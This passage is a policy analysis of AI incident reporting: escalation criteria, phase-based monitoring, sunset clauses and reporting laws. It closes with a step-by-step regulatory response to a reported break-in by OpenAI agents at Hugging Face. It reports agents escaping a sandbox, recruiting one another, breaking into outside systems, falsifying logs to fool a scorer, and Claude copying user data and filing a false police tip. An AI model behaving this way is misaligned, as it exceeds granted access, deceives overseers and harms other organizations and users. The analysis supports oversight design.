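Gomez and colleagues designed triggers for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors take each incident through eight criteria:

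1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or did a developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation at once, even if no harm has followed.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, assessors judge them as a group.
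5. How severe is the harm?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

The criteria determine whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or take no international action. When Gomez and colleagues tried them on ten cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The fourth criterion was especially useful. For example, users of the chatbot Grok were at one point creating about 6,700 sexualized images of people every hour without their consent. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but together they were serious enough to escalate.

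That decision took more judgment than the list suggests. The paper reports that the images passed the severity test, which requires a 4, even though they did not reach 4 in any single category of harm by the scale's figures. Assessors had to combine several lower scores, and the scale has no method for doing so. The ten cases were also chosen to cover serious risks, so the exercise tests for missed dangers better than it tests for false alarms.

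Triggers of this kind work badly for harms that never stop. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger activated by that figure would stay active permanently, and many of these people would have been ill without a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator would similarly look for an abnormal rise in the rate of such cases. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, because they now use different categories.

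Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, also focus on rates. They place each type of harm in one of six phases:

- no known cases
- rare
- expanding rapidly, without effective controls
- common and uncontrolled
- common but reduced by controls
- rare because controls work

Officials would choose measures to suit the harm's phase. A harm with no known cases might need only monitoring, while one that is expanding rapidly might justify compulsory reporting and audits. A harm counts as expanding only if cases grow faster than use of the technology, so its phase would not change if both doubled.

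The researchers tested statistical models on 75 incidents with self-driving cars, for which California publishes the miles driven. Press reports reached the database an average of 170 days late, and 57% of the months had no incidents at all. The researchers concluded that a model can't reliably determine the phase by itself and that a panel of experts should decide with its help. Deepfakes were a harder case because they had to estimate exposure from the popularity of GitHub projects, which is a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes. They acknowledged that different analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently.

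The two proposals suit different problems, though they seem to conflict because one relies on preset triggers and the other rejects automatic triggers based on counts. Officials can set the response to stolen model weights in advance, because each theft is an emergency however many came before it. A slow rise in chatbot complaints could reflect more harm or just more users, so a panel should judge which it is.

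The response can be partly automatic too. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends handling accidental losses of control with circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. For an AI system that deliberately works against its operators, he recommends a planned series of stronger measures that people must authorize. His proposal concerns catastrophes, but the idea of a circuit breaker also works for smaller events. It's less clear what to do when nobody yet knows whether the loss of control is accidental or deliberate.

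### Letting emergency rules expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues for a presumption in favor of temporary laws when governments respond to newly recognized risks, because legislators can decide again once they know more. Roberta Romano's *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) makes a similar case about financial crises. It argues that legislators in a crisis have little information, tend to adopt proposals that are already available, and pass laws that are hard to repeal.

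The Patriot Act shows that a sunset clause can make lawmakers reconsider a rule without leading them to drop it. Congress passed the act six weeks after September 11 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline forced a debate, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

Sunset clauses can also end rules too early. American security rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them in time, although nobody had shown that the danger had passed.

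The value of a sunset clause depends on how well legislators will later decide whether to renew the rule. Suppose again that a measure costs $1 million a year and is worth $3 million a year if the chance of disaster is 1%, but only $300,000 if it is 0.1%. If the two probabilities are equally likely in five years, keeping the rule regardless would yield an average net benefit of $650,000 a year. If legislators would correctly drop an unneeded rule nine times out of ten, a sunset does better only if they would also renew a needed one at least 69% of the time. A legislature that often misses deadlines may not meet that threshold.

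It therefore makes sense for some parts of a law to last longer than others. A duty to report incidents costs little and produces evidence for later decisions, so it can be permanent. An order that takes a product off the market is expensive and relies on early information, so it could expire after two weeks unless the government publishes its reasons for continuing it.

### What three laws require companies to report

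The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare the laws' definitions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
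| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Only one clause in the law's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke that behavior.

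The EU's deadlines apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. The code goes further than the Act's definition by including serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline. But the Act exempts most research and testing before a model's release.

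California collects some information without waiting for an incident. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. This could matter because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state publishes only anonymous or combined information about them. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

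### Which 2026 incidents the laws would have caught

The table applies each definition to the main events of 2026 as if the law had been in force and had covered the company and the place. The EU column uses the definition in the Act, without the code.

| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Only if the damage was serious harm to property | California said no; the deception clause is arguable |
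| Claude's break-in that copied user data and deleted records | Possibly, as a breach of privacy rights or harm to property | No |
| Anthropic's other three break-ins | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI's break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI's leak of 53 user images | Possibly, if they identified real people | No |
| Claude's false police tip and visa applications | Probably not | No |
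| Amazon's way around Fable 5's safeguards | No | No |

California's definition clearly covers none of them. At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local adds that the law did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

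The official's answer about Hugging Face may have been premature. METR published its findings about falsified logs 16 days after the hearing. The agents were taking a hacking test rather than one designed to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests arguably doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small experiments meant to fool a scorer and did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Either reading is possible, so a company's lawyers could decide the matter without telling anyone.

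A definition based on conduct would have done better. For example, a rule could require companies to report every case in which an AI system enters another organization's computers without permission, even if it happens during a test or does no damage. That rule would have covered Hugging Face, all four of Anthropic's break-ins and the Medicare portal. It would still have missed the police tip, which used a public form, and Amazon's bypass, but neither seems serious enough to need an urgent report.

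### Objections to preset rules

Definitions written today may not fit future AI. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by that summer it already did not cover the year's most important incidents. Regular revision can help. Gailmard and colleagues point out that California has amended its data breach law several times, for example to include biometric data. Rules about conduct will probably also stay relevant longer than rules about a model's size or training cost, because breaking into a stranger's server is a problem whatever kind of model does it.

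Others worry that modest, adjustable rules waste a rare chance to pass a strong law. In 1937 the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that drugs were safe before selling them. That requirement has lasted, but it might not have if Congress had needed to vote to renew it after a few years without a disaster. A recent example is SB 1047, a stricter AI bill that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

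Wiener is defending his own bill, and nobody can know whether its audits would have found the weak sandbox. But the objection is right about institutions, because an inspectorate or a power to investigate takes years to build and is hard to create without public pressure. Legislators should therefore use a policy window to create them and leave the details to later revision.

Compulsory reporting could overwhelm an agency. If companies reported 20,000 questionable actions a year and each report took an official two hours to read, reading them would occupy about 20 people full-time. Duplication would make this worse. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of severe events and expanding it later, as American drug regulators did with one of their monitoring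 systems. Companies could report other events as quarterly totals, along with the number of runs they searched.

Reporting rules can also lead companies to keep quiet or avoid writing things down. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. Some firms keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits. Protecting near-miss reports should help with underreporting, and a separate duty to keep logs should help with missing records.

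Some evidence suggests that mandates prevent harm despite these problems. One study found that when American states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. The same study found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A broad exemption for AI testing could create a similar loophole, since a company can describe many activities as tests.

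### The Hugging Face break-in, step by step

The procedure would have started in May, well before the attack, when an OpenAI team first noticed the agents' messages and unauthorized internet access. With a protected reporting system, the team could have sent a near-miss report to everyone responsible for the server and stated in it how many runs the team had checked.

METR estimates that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the July attack. If there were 30,000 agents, about 4% used the board and 2.3% attacked. Because the agents recruited one another, analysts should treat the attack as one large incident, not as 700 independent failures.

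Investigators with a legal right of access would then establish what happened, including what METR had to leave out. They would ask why tests resumed so soon. Agents gained administrator access to an internal software server on June 26 and overloaded it on July 4. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and paused some tests, but approved a restart on July 7. The attorney general would separately investigate who was to blame, without using what employees told the investigators.

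The next step is to rate the incident, using assumed figures here. Suppose the break-in cost $10 million to clean up and had a 2% chance of turning into a $2 billion disaster, for example if agents had tampered with software that thousands of companies download from Hugging Face. The incident then rates as a $50 million loss. Suppose also that after OpenAI has closed this hole, new ones would lead to one such escape a year.

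| Measure | Share of escapes it prevents | Worth per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test networks with live monitoring | 80% | $40 million | $15 million |
| A permanent ban on hacking tests | 90% | $45 million | $200 million |
| A government power to order shutdowns | 5% | $2.5 million | $5 million |

On these assumptions, only isolation and monitoring are worth their cost. The ban would still not be justified if the chance of disaster was 20%. It would then be worth $369 million a year, more than it costs, but isolation would provide $328 million of that for $15 million. The shutdown power looks poor because it would have done little in this case. At a 20% chance of disaster, it would be worth $20.5 million, more than it costs. It may also be worth having against other dangers, but its supporters would have to show that separately.

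A short pause differs from a ban because another escape may be quite likely until OpenAI finds and closes the hole. If the chance is 50% over the next two weeks, the expected loss is $25 million. Pausing hacking tests for those two weeks would cost about $8 million and prevent about 90% of that loss, or $22.5 million.

Two triggers would put this into effect. The lower trigger applies when an agent gains access that its operators did not grant, even if only to the company's own systems. The developer must then stop that type of run until someone outside the team confirms that the security hole is closed. This trigger would have applied in May and again by July 5. The higher trigger applies when an agent enters another organization's systems without permission. The developer must then report within 24 hours, pause similar tests and admit the investigators.

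The higher trigger would have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed its part the day after discovering it, about when a 24-hour report would have been due. The lower trigger could have prevented the attack if employees had obeyed it and the outside check had been competent.

The pause would end when independent testers had tried and failed to get out of the rebuilt sandbox. It would also lapse after 30 days unless the regulator published evidence for extending it. The duty to report would be permanent. The regulator would review the rule on isolated networks after a year, using the near-miss reports and run counts it had collected. If escapes per million runs had fallen by much less than the expected 80%, it should work out why before renewing the rule.
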